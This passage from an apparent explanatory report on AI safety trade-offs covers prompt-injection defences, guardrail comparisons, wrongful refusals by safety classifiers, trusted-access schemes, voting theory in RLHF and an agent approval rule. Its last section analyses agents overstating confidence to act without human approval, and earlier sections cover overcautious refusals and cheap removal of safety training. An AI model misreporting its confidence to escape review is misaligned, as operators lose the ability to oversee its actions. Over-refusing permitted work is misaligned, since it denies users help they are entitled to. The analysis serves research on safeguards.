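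Flexible designs can still perform well. *ATrust* (2026) adjusts which information an agent trusts as a task goes on, because fixed rules tend to discard observations that the agent needs later. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the attack success rate from 50.19% to 3.61%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by 1.67%. An operator who can tolerate a few successful attacks may prefer this to a stricter design that completes far fewer ordinary tasks.

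All of these designs treat the user's request as trusted, so they offer no protection against a user who asks an agent to do harm.

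## Must a safeguard that resists misuse be less useful or less open?

Users with harmful aims often ask for the same things as users with legitimate ones. For example, an attacker and a security engineer may both want to know how to exploit a particular software flaw. Researchers call such requests, and the answers to them, dual-use. On other requests, developers have made models both safer and more helpful. For dual-use answers, a proof from July 2026 shows that no safeguard can be useful, reliable and open to everyone at once if attackers can imitate legitimate users perfectly. Some developers now give up some openness by reserving their least restricted models for people they have vetted.

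### Comparing guardrails on the market

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a guardrail cannot block more harmful content without making the system less useful, slowing it down or blocking more harmless content. They tested this by comparing 22 guardrail set-ups: commercial services, open-source guardrails such as small classifiers, and general language models told to act as moderators. They tested each language model with a short prompt, a detailed one, and one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

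They used five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts, some of which only looked harmful. The score, called F1, combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. This table gives the average across each group of five sets for some of the guardrails:

| Guardrail | Harmless prompts | Attacks | Seconds per attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
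| Vijil's small classifier | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short prompt | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed prompt | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.93 | 0.92 | 8.6 |

Some of these results do look like a trade-off. Azure's service scored perfectly on one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but scored 0.01 on one set of attacks. Claude with reasoning did well on attacks but took more than eight seconds per prompt.

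However, on these averages, 19 of the 22 guardrail set-ups scored worse than some other set-up on both harmless prompts and attacks. The detailed prompt also improved Gemini's detection of attacks without hurting its score on harmless prompts. With that prompt, Gemini took slightly longer on attacks but was faster on the harmless sets.

The ranking also deserves some caution, because Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose service has the highest average score on attacks. They built two of the five attack sets, one of which targets guardrails that can't read long prompts. On the three sets that already existed, the service ranks 13th.

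Even a perfectly fair comparison could not prove the hypothesis, because someone could still build a 23rd guardrail that is best at everything.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

One way to improve on all of these guardrails is to stop treating the decision as a choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5.

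OpenAI had trained earlier models to refuse when a request seemed to have a bad purpose. As a result, their answers depended too much on how the request was worded. In one test, its o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to".

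Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. During training, one grader scores how helpful the answer is and another scores how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
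|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Overview with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The scores in this table are only illustrative, but the last row shows a weakness of the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy. But because the formula multiplies the scores, an answer with a small violation can score higher than a compliant one if it is much more helpful.

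The better-controlled test of the method compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The other test compared o3 with GPT-5, which also differ in many other ways. Both used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations.

In the cleaner test, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and kept safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among the safe answers, helpfulness rose for all three types of request. From o3 to GPT-5, safety rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

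Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2.

Human reviewers also preferred the new method. In the cleaner test, they rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so this result doesn't depend on OpenAI's definition of safety.

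GPT-5's remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

This is good evidence that refusal training was not on the frontier. Other researchers have since looked for ways to get similar benefits without retraining. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

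But a partial answer is less useful to someone who needs the missing part. Asked the firework question, GPT-5 recommended safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit template without numbers. A licensed pyrotechnician would have had to find the numbers elsewhere.

### Wrongful refusals in 2026

System cards, in which developers report how they tested a new model, now usually cover wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high share of harmful requests, and that its rate of wrongful refusals was among the lowest of any recent model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than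 other recent Claude models.

Those results describe the model's own behaviour. Fable, the version open to the public, also has separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, which have blocked far more harmless work. When they detect a possible risk, a less capable model takes over. Soon after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* described outside testers' findings. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35%, and the classifiers labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

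Anthropic had also tried safeguards that users couldn't see, and Mowshowitz quotes its apology for them in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company explained that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible ones are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

By September, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, though they still triggered more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic left a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It had described Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

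Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. An operator who hands risky requests to a second model therefore has to secure that model too.

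A better classifier could recover those 5.1 points without helping attackers. Better rules can also help with some real security questions. Segal, Linder and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that bans on whole topics restrict legitimate defenders too much and work poorly when attackers disguise a request or split it into parts. They propose weighing how much an answer would help an attack against how much it would help a defence. But if an answer would greatly help both, the right decision depends on who is asking.

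### When attackers can copy everything a safeguard sees

Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, turn this problem into a theorem. A safeguard has to decide whether to answer before anyone knows how the user will use the answer. It can look at the request, the conversation so far and the user's stated reasons, but an attacker can copy all of these. Wu and colleagues conclude that three things cannot coexist:

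- Useful capability: legitimate users get the dual-use answers they need.
- Reliable safety: attackers get little help, whatever they try.
- Open access: anyone can use the system, without having to prove who they are.

They derive an exact floor, meaning the least help that a safeguard must give to the worst-case attacker if it keeps a given amount of usefulness. A simplified version of the game, with made-up numbers, shows where the floor comes from:

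1. Suppose a safeguard keeps 90% of the usefulness that legitimate users would get from an unrestricted model.
2. An attacker picks a legitimate user at random and copies that user's request and conversation.
3. The safeguard sees the same evidence in both cases, so on average it releases the same 90% to the attacker.
4. Suppose an answer gives an attacker 0.6 units of help for each unit of usefulness to a legitimate user. The attacker then gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 units.

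In general:

floor = help to attackers per unit of usefulness × share of usefulness kept

Keeping all the usefulness would leave a floor of 0.6, and keeping half would leave 0.3. The floor reaches zero only when the safeguard refuses every such request. Attackers may do better than the floor by looking for the requests that get the fullest answers or by trying again after a refusal.

The total variation limit from the section on what monitors cannot detect applies to users as well as actions. If attackers leave exactly the same evidence as legitimate users, the total variation distance between the two groups' evidence is 0, so a safeguard cannot stop a larger share of attackers than the share of legitimate users it turns away.

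A model can have any two of the three properties. A model that answers everyone is useful and open. A model that refuses every dual-use request is open and reliable, but many professionals would find it useless. A model available only to trusted people may be useful and reliable.

The theorem matters only for dual-use answers. A soup recipe doesn't help an attacker, so its floor is zero even if the safeguard always provides it. If an answer has no legitimate use, legitimate users lose nothing when the safeguard refuses to give it. Wrongful refusals of harmless science questions are therefore errors that a developer can fix, not consequences of the trilemma.

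Partial answers can also lower the floor. Suppose a general overview keeps 70% of the usefulness but gives an attacker only 0.1 units of help per unit of usefulness. The floor then drops from 0.54 to 0.07. Partial answers help little on subjects where defenders and attackers need the same details.

### How realistic is perfect copying?

Whether the theorem applies to a real system depends on how well attackers can imitate legitimate users. Anyone can type "I am authorised to test this system", and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Other evidence of legitimacy, such as an account with a year of ordinary use, takes more work to copy.

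If attackers copy legitimate users imperfectly, a safeguard can stop a larger share of attackers than of legitimate users. Suppose the distance between the two groups' evidence is 0.2. A safeguard that turns away 10% of legitimate users could then stop up to 30% of attackers, compared with 10% if the copying were perfect. But attackers who learn what distinguishes them can change it, which reduces the distance.

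The floor also applies to each attempt and doesn't predict total harm. Banning accounts after the first sign of misuse can make attacks slower and more expensive, even though it can't take back an answer already given. Bans work less well when anyone can open a new account.

### Credentials that are hard to copy

A safeguard can get past the floor if it has evidence that attackers can't easily copy. Wu and colleagues propose adding trusted credentials, such as proof that a user works for a hospital or a security company, to existing safeguards. A credential has to be hard to copy and also predict how its holder will use the answers. A driving licence may be hard to forge, but it gives very little evidence about whether its holder plans to attack a power station.

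Suppose that a safeguard gives dual-use answers only to people with a credential, that people who can get one receive 70% of the legitimate usefulness, and that 2% of attackers also get one. The average attacker then receives 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 units of help. A safeguard without credentials that kept the same 70% would give the average attacker at least 0.42 units.

In this example, the floor disappears only if no attacker obtains a credential and nobody who holds one misuses it. Wu and colleagues likewise find that eliminating the floor requires a stronger condition than reducing it.

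*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes a more detailed version. The system sorts each answer into a content category and checks whether the user has the credential for that category. A virologist could then get help with virology but not with hacking. The paper argues that this would reduce both wrongful refusals and harmful answers. It still depends on sorting answers correctly, and a weak classifier might misclassify a stronger model's answers. To avoid this problem, the paper suggests building the sorting into the model with techniques for making models forget selected knowledge.

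If anyone can download a model, its developer can't check credentials, watch for misuse or withdraw access to a copy. Users can also remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. They would therefore keep open weights for less capable models and allow only vetted organisations to use the most powerful ones. They acknowledge that this restriction has drawbacks, since open weights allow private use, independent audits and adaptation to neglected languages.

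### Trusted access in practice

In April 2026, Anthropic began a large programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a preview of Claude Mythos so they could use its hacking ability to secure their software. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), and ITPro lists Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among them. In June, Anthropic let these users upgrade to Mythos 5 and released Fable 5 to the public.

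The programme has since grown. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) invites organisations to apply through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. Those that pass get the same model as everyone else, but with weaker restrictions in the relevant field.

Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities without giving customers direct access to the model. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. All enterprise customers can use the product. Because it limits the kinds of output, an attacker could do less with the model, and Anthropic doesn't need to vet each user as carefully. But the product is useful only for the jobs Anthropic built it to do.

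### The price of trusted access

The most direct drawback is that legitimate users can be excluded. In the example above, they lost 30% of the usefulness because some of them couldn't get a credential. Programmes that vet organisations favour people who belong to one, so an independent security researcher may find it harder to qualify than a Microsoft employee. The 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench show that people outside the programme can also lose help with ordinary work.

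Users also lose some privacy. In Toh and Jain's proposal, people can use the least capable models anonymously, but operators must identify every user of the most capable ones, log their activity and be able to trace it to an accountable party. A company that uses such a model to look for flaws in its own software would have to trust the operator with records of those flaws.

Credentials can also fall into the wrong hands. The average of 0.012 in the earlier example combines the 98% of attackers who get nothing with the 2% who get the full 0.6. A well-funded group willing to bribe an employee or break into a vetted company's network may have a much higher than 2% chance of succeeding. With hosted access, the operator can at least notice unusual activity and revoke the credential, but the attacker keeps any answers received before then.

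Someone has to decide who gets access, and that decision carries a great deal of power. The developer mostly decides at present, but governments can intervene. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. According to paddo, Fable 5 returned in July.

Toh and Jain compare three options for who assigns models to access levels. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody independently checks their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slower and use cruder rules. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that publishes its criteria and the evidence it requires.

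The Guardian's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) recommends a more radical alternative, public funding for open-source models. The essay objects that companies keep their safety trade-offs secret and expect the public to trust them. Open models would make those choices visible and leave no company in charge of access. They would still face the trilemma, because attackers could use them too. The essay partly accepts this trade-off, since it calls for systems that achieve useful goals "without so much power".

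## Can training on human feedback represent everyone, stay affordable and resist manipulation?

Training a model on human feedback requires someone to decide whose preferences it learns and how to combine them. According to one recent trilemma, no affordable method can both represent everyone and be robust, but this doesn't follow from the trilemma's own definition of representing people. Older voting theorems set firmer limits, although developers can change some of the assumptions behind them.

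*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is e^(A's score) ÷ (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score)), so if A scores one point higher, people prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores. Each answer has only one score, so if people disagree, the training has to merge their preferences into that score.

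### The claim about cost

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, claim that no RLHF system can have all three of these properties:

- Representativeness: the system's estimate of how much people value its behaviour, on average, is within ε of the population's true average.
- Tractability: the data and computing power needed grow no faster than a polynomial.
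- Robustness: the system withstands attacks and changes in the conditions of use, within a tolerance δ.

For a global population, they claim that reaching an ε of 0.01 and a δ of 0.001 takes on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions that describe the context of a request, so each extra dimension doubles the operations needed.

The paper estimates the total at between 10¹⁶ and 10⁵¹ operations. If these are ordinary arithmetic operations, a single modern AI chip could do 10¹⁶ in about ten seconds, while 10⁵¹ is far beyond any existing computer. Whether the limit matters therefore depends almost entirely on d.

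### How many people does an average take?

The definition of representativeness is much easier to meet than the bound suggests. Suppose a developer wants to know how much people value one fixed policy (a particular way for the model to behave), and each person's value lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a sample size that ensures an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence:

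ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 people

The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so a random sample of 18,400 is enough for a city or for the whole world.

Sahoo and colleagues estimate that current systems use about 1,000 samples and have an error of about 0.3. A random sample of 1,000 people would give an error of at most about 0.04, with the same confidence. The larger error must come mainly from who the raters are, and hiring more people from the same pool wouldn't remove it. Mishra noted in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) that about half of OpenAI's raters were from the Philippines or Bangladesh. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to select representative members.

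### Where the cost becomes exponential

The cost rises if the estimate has to be accurate for more than one average. The table keeps the error at 0.01 and requires 95% confidence that every estimate in the row is accurate:

| What has to be accurate | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| The average for one policy | 18,400 people |
| The averages for a million policies | 87,500 people |
| The average for one policy in each of 1,000 separate groups | 53 million people |
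| The average for one policy in each of 2⁵⁰ unrelated contexts | more than 10¹⁵ answers |

Adding policies barely increases the number of people needed, although each person would have to judge every policy or give answers that predict those judgments. Adding groups increases the number roughly in proportion. The figure for 1,000 groups falls within the range of 10 million to 100 million samples that Sahoo and colleagues consider necessary for global representation. But however many overlapping groups there are, the number of people needed can't exceed the world's population, because asking everyone gives the exact average for every group.

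The number of contexts has no such ceiling. Fifty yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is a child or whether the question is medical, describe 2⁵⁰ contexts. If knowing people's views in one context doesn't help predict their views in any other, a developer has to collect answers in all of them. This is a natural source of the factor of 2^d.

The definition of representativeness doesn't include this requirement. To estimate an average across contexts, one can pick a random context for each random person, and 18,400 answers are again enough. Robustness might add the requirement, since an attacker could look for a context that nobody tested.

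Even then, a general proof that the required data grows exponentially would have to assume that preferences in different contexts don't follow a simple pattern. If each feature raised or lowered the value of a policy by a fixed amount, 51 numbers would describe all 2⁵⁰ contexts, and a developer could estimate them from a polynomial amount of data. Real preferences are more complicated, but reward models are useful only because judgments in one context help to predict judgments in others.

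Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their "complexity sketches" use worst-case reasoning and may overstate the resources needed in particular settings. They also think current systems could improve a lot before reaching any theoretical limit.

### Arrow's theorem

A firmer limit concerns how to combine preferences after collecting them. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied methods that turn individual rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for such a method:

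- Unrestricted domain: it works for any rankings that people might have.
- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

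Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and more than one person. Majority voting on each pair, for example, can produce a cycle. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Adding raters or computing power doesn't change Arrow's result.

Designers usually avoid a dictator by giving up independence, as RLHF does. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that standard RLHF ranks options like a Borda count, which adds up how often each option beats the others. In its example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so training would favour red.

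Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Including green therefore changes the order of red and blue, even though everyone prefers red to green. In RLHF, the result can also depend on which other answers the developer happened to include.

Other voting rules can give other results. Conitzer and colleagues show this with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
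| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under a Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which resolves the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority. A developer who trains a reward model chooses such a rule, perhaps without knowing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box".

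### Does Arrow's theorem rule out alignment?

Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen that RLHF can't align a model with everyone through a democratic process. Arrow's theorem shows only that every method must break at least one of the five conditions. A developer can still choose a reasonable method and explain which condition it breaks. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule, which would help with that explanation.

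According to Sen's theorem, no method of choosing an outcome can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people each the final say over a choice that concerns only that person. In Mishra's example, a model can state that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not (2), or that the matter is complicated (3). From best to worst, one rater ranks these outputs 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1.

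These rankings don't produce a conflict. If the first rater decides between 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3, output 2 is consistent with both decisions, and no other output is better for both raters. There would be a conflict if the second rater's ranking were 1, 2, 3. The first rater's decision would then rule out 1 and the second's would rule out 3, leaving only 2, but both raters would prefer 1.

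### Ratings and restricted preferences

Arrow's framework ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 people rate answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while 40 people rate A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. A wins a vote by 60 to 40, but B's average rating is 0.66 and A's is only 0.40. Averaging ratings never produces a cycle, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, and the order of A and B depends only on their own ratings.

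Averaging people's ratings is meaningful only if a rating of 0.6 means the same thing from each person. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense, while Sen extended Arrow's framework to include them. Averaging also lets people gain more influence by exaggerating their ratings.

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to drop the requirement that a method handle every possible set of rankings. Suppose answers range from very cautious to very permissive, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of people, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the median person's favourite beats every other answer. But disagreements about AI rarely fall along a single scale.

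A more flexible restriction describes each answer by a list of features and each person by the weight they give each feature. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, under this restriction, alignment is a case of "linear social choice", the study of how to combine such preferences.

Even with this restriction, ordinary training can break the Pareto condition, which many voting rules meet easily. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example with one voter, whose preferences are therefore unanimous. The table uses specific numbers for a voter who gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1:

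| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to the voter | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The voter prefers answer c to answer b, but the reward model ranks b higher. The total size of the model's weights is limited, and nearly all of it goes to the first feature because that feature clearly separates answer a from the other two. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreements among several voters can have the same effect without any explicit limit.

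More complex reward models can still fail the condition, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear reward models can meet it, under suitable assumptions, if the training comparisons cover every direction evenly and the answers in each pair differ by the same amount. Real datasets don't look like this. Developers could choose or reweight comparisons to get closer, but the result might still contradict a majority.

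### Raters who misreport their preferences

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who lie to influence the model. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others report. The paper shows that two existing methods are not strategyproof, and that under one of them a single dishonest rater can make the result almost worthless by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

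They then prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

Picking a rater at random and following that person's wishes is also strategyproof, but it can do just as badly. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite answer worth 1 to that rater and 0 to everyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to all of them. A randomly chosen rater picks their own favourite, so the average benefit is 0.1 instead of 0.99.

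This limit also depends on allowing every possible set of preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues nearly avoid it by assuming that preferences are linear and that the model can adjust each feature independently. Their method takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. If three raters give politeness weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the third changes theirs to 100, the average rises from 2 to about 34 but the median stays at 2.

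With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method falls short of the best possible result by at most:

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

So under these assumptions, a method can serve the average person well and resist lying with a polynomial amount of data, though that may still be far too much. With ten features and 1,000 raters, the first term is 0.1, and getting the second down to 0.1 takes about a billion comparisons from each rater. This is an upper bound, so the method may need many fewer comparisons in practice.

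### Several answers or several models

A developer doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. A maximal lottery picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other answer is expected to beat the pick in a majority vote. In the three-person cycle, it picks each option a third of the time. In the colour example, it always picks blue because blue beats both other colours. The lottery avoids Arrow's conflict by producing probabilities instead of a ranking.

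Another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model to do as well as possible for the people it serves worst. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that raters can manipulate this method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says both approaches make the voting rule more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

Mishra recommends training separate models for groups with shared values. This reduces disagreement among the people each model serves, but removes it only if every group has one member or agrees completely. The number of people needed also rises with the number of groups. Estimating the average value of one policy in each of 100 groups takes about 1.8 million people in total, or more if all the estimates have to be accurate at once.

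Separate models work best for private matters such as tone. They don't settle disputes about behaviour that affects other people, such as whether a model should help write political propaganda. Sen's conflict can also return if people care about what other people's models do.

### Gaikwad's trilemma

Even if everyone agreed, the reward model could still be wrong. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) claims that no feedback-based method can guarantee unlimited optimisation, perfect capture of human values and reliable performance in new conditions all at once. This claim and the one by Sahoo and colleagues are both called the "Alignment Trilemma". *The Alignment Trilemma* uses the name for a third claim, about direct alignment, capability preservation and "meta-alignment".

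Gaikwad defines the alignment gap as the average difference between the reward for a model's answers and their true value to people. The proof uses a lower bound on this gap. Leaving out the terms for noise and changed conditions, it is:

gap ≥ starting gap + aβ − cβ²

Here β is how strongly training optimises the reward, and a and c are positive constants. Gaikwad argues that the gap must grow as β grows without limit because the term aβ dominates, but cβ² grows faster than aβ. If the starting gap is 0, a is 0.1 and c is 0.05, the bound is 0.05 when β is 1 but −4 when β is 10. Rewards and values both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never be below −1, and a bound of −4 gives no information. Gaikwad also derives the bound only for small β, so the proof doesn't support the trilemma.

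An imperfect reward can be harmless. Suppose a correct answer has a true value of 1 and a reward of 0.9, while a wrong answer has 0 for both. Stronger optimisation still only makes the model more likely to answer correctly. Optimisation becomes dangerous when the reward model overrates bad answers so much that they get the highest scores.

In Gaikwad's small tests, which cost less than $250, the gap grew with optimisation under all five training methods. A stricter limit on how far training could move the model from its starting point slowed this growth by 18%. The tests measured a trade-off, and Gaikwad says in the abstract that the paper does not offer a definitive impossibility theorem.

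*EvalSafetyGap*, which uses a similar triad as a checklist, accepts that a method can improve all three properties in a particular setting. Because stronger optimisation can raise or lower true value, it treats the effect as something to measure. For any method, it recommends asking what the training optimised, how developers checked that this matched the real goal, and under which new conditions they tested it. The check has to be independent of the reward model, because a test that shares the reward model's errors would miss them.

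## Must an agent give up helpfulness, honest confidence or independence?

Even a well-trained agent needs a rule for when it may act without asking a person first. One option is to let it proceed when it reports enough confidence and to require approval otherwise. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves that if the agent's most helpful action is sometimes too uncertain to pass such a rule, the agent cannot always choose that action, report its true chance of success and also act without approval. The proof is valid, but independence is the easiest of the three to give up, and the rule is usually meant to limit it.

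### Three measures and an approval rule

For each task, the agent chooses an action and reports its confidence that the action will succeed. The operator sees this report but not the true chance of success. The paper measures three properties:

- Helpfulness is the average value of the actions the agent chooses, whether or not the operator approves them.
- Calibration is how closely each report matches the true chance of success. The paper mainly uses the Brier score, which penalises the square of the difference, so the best report is always the true one.
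- Autonomy is the average chance that the rule lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the rule requires approval below 90% confidence. A coding agent can repair a whole fault, which works 80% of the time, or half of it, which works 95% of the time. If a full repair is worth 1 and a half repair 0.5, their expected values are 0.8 and 0.475, so the full repair is the best action. The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions:

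1. An agent with maximum helpfulness chooses the full repair.
2. If it is also perfectly calibrated, it reports 80%.
3. Because 80% is below 90%, the agent can't act alone, so its autonomy is below the maximum.

It can still have any two of the properties:

| Properties kept | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness and calibration | Chooses the full repair, reports 80% and asks |
| Helpfulness and autonomy | Chooses the full repair, reports 90% and acts alone |
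| Calibration and autonomy | Chooses the half repair, reports 95% and acts alone |

The last row requires a cautious action reliable enough to pass. Without one, an honest agent can't act alone on that task.

The proof also requires every individual report to be accurate. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on four fifths of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, which averages 92%. If it reports 92% for every task, its reports are correct on average and always pass the rule. They would also pass common calibration tests, but they wouldn't help the operator identify the risky tasks.

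### When overstating pays

The paper then asks what an agent will do if training rewards both calibration and approved work. Its formula amounts to:

score = value of the action if approved − k × (reported confidence − true chance)²

Here k is the weight training puts on calibration relative to approved work. In the repair example, overstating by ten percentage points scores 0.8 − 0.01k, and the half repair scores 0.475. Asking scores zero, because the formula gives no credit for an action the rule rejects.

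If k is 10, overstating earns 0.7 and is the best choice. If k is above 32.5, the half repair is better. A heavier penalty for false confidence therefore makes this agent honest but less helpful, and it still never asks. If a reviewer approved the full repair and the agent received full credit for it, asking would earn 0.8, more than either alternative. The agent has an incentive to overstate because it gets less credit when it asks, and a developer can change how that credit is assigned.

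An agent can learn to misreport its confidence without intending to deceive, since training can favour whichever reports score best. Under a sharp threshold, training that starts from honest reports and makes only small changes may leave them honest, because reporting 81% instead of 80% brings a penalty and no benefit. Training that tries a wider range of reports can reveal that reporting 90% scores higher.

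An operator can catch the overstatement by comparing reports with results, but this takes a lot of data. By the paper's formula, about 600 comparable tasks are enough to detect a ten-point overstatement with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. Detecting a one-point overstatement would take about 60,000.

### Would a different approval rule help?

An operator could replace the sharp threshold with a rule under which the chance of approval rises gradually with confidence. The agent then gains a little from every small exaggeration. For small overstatements, the best one is roughly:

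value of the action × slope of the rule ÷ 2k

If the action is worth 0.8, k is 20 and each extra point of stated confidence adds two points to the chance of approval, the agent overstates its confidence by about four points. The incentive to overstate disappears completely only under a rule where approval doesn't depend on stated confidence, and such a rule can't screen out risky actions.

The paper finds that the operator often does best with a sharp threshold set higher than the success rate it actually wants:

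threshold = wanted success rate + √(value of the action ÷ k)

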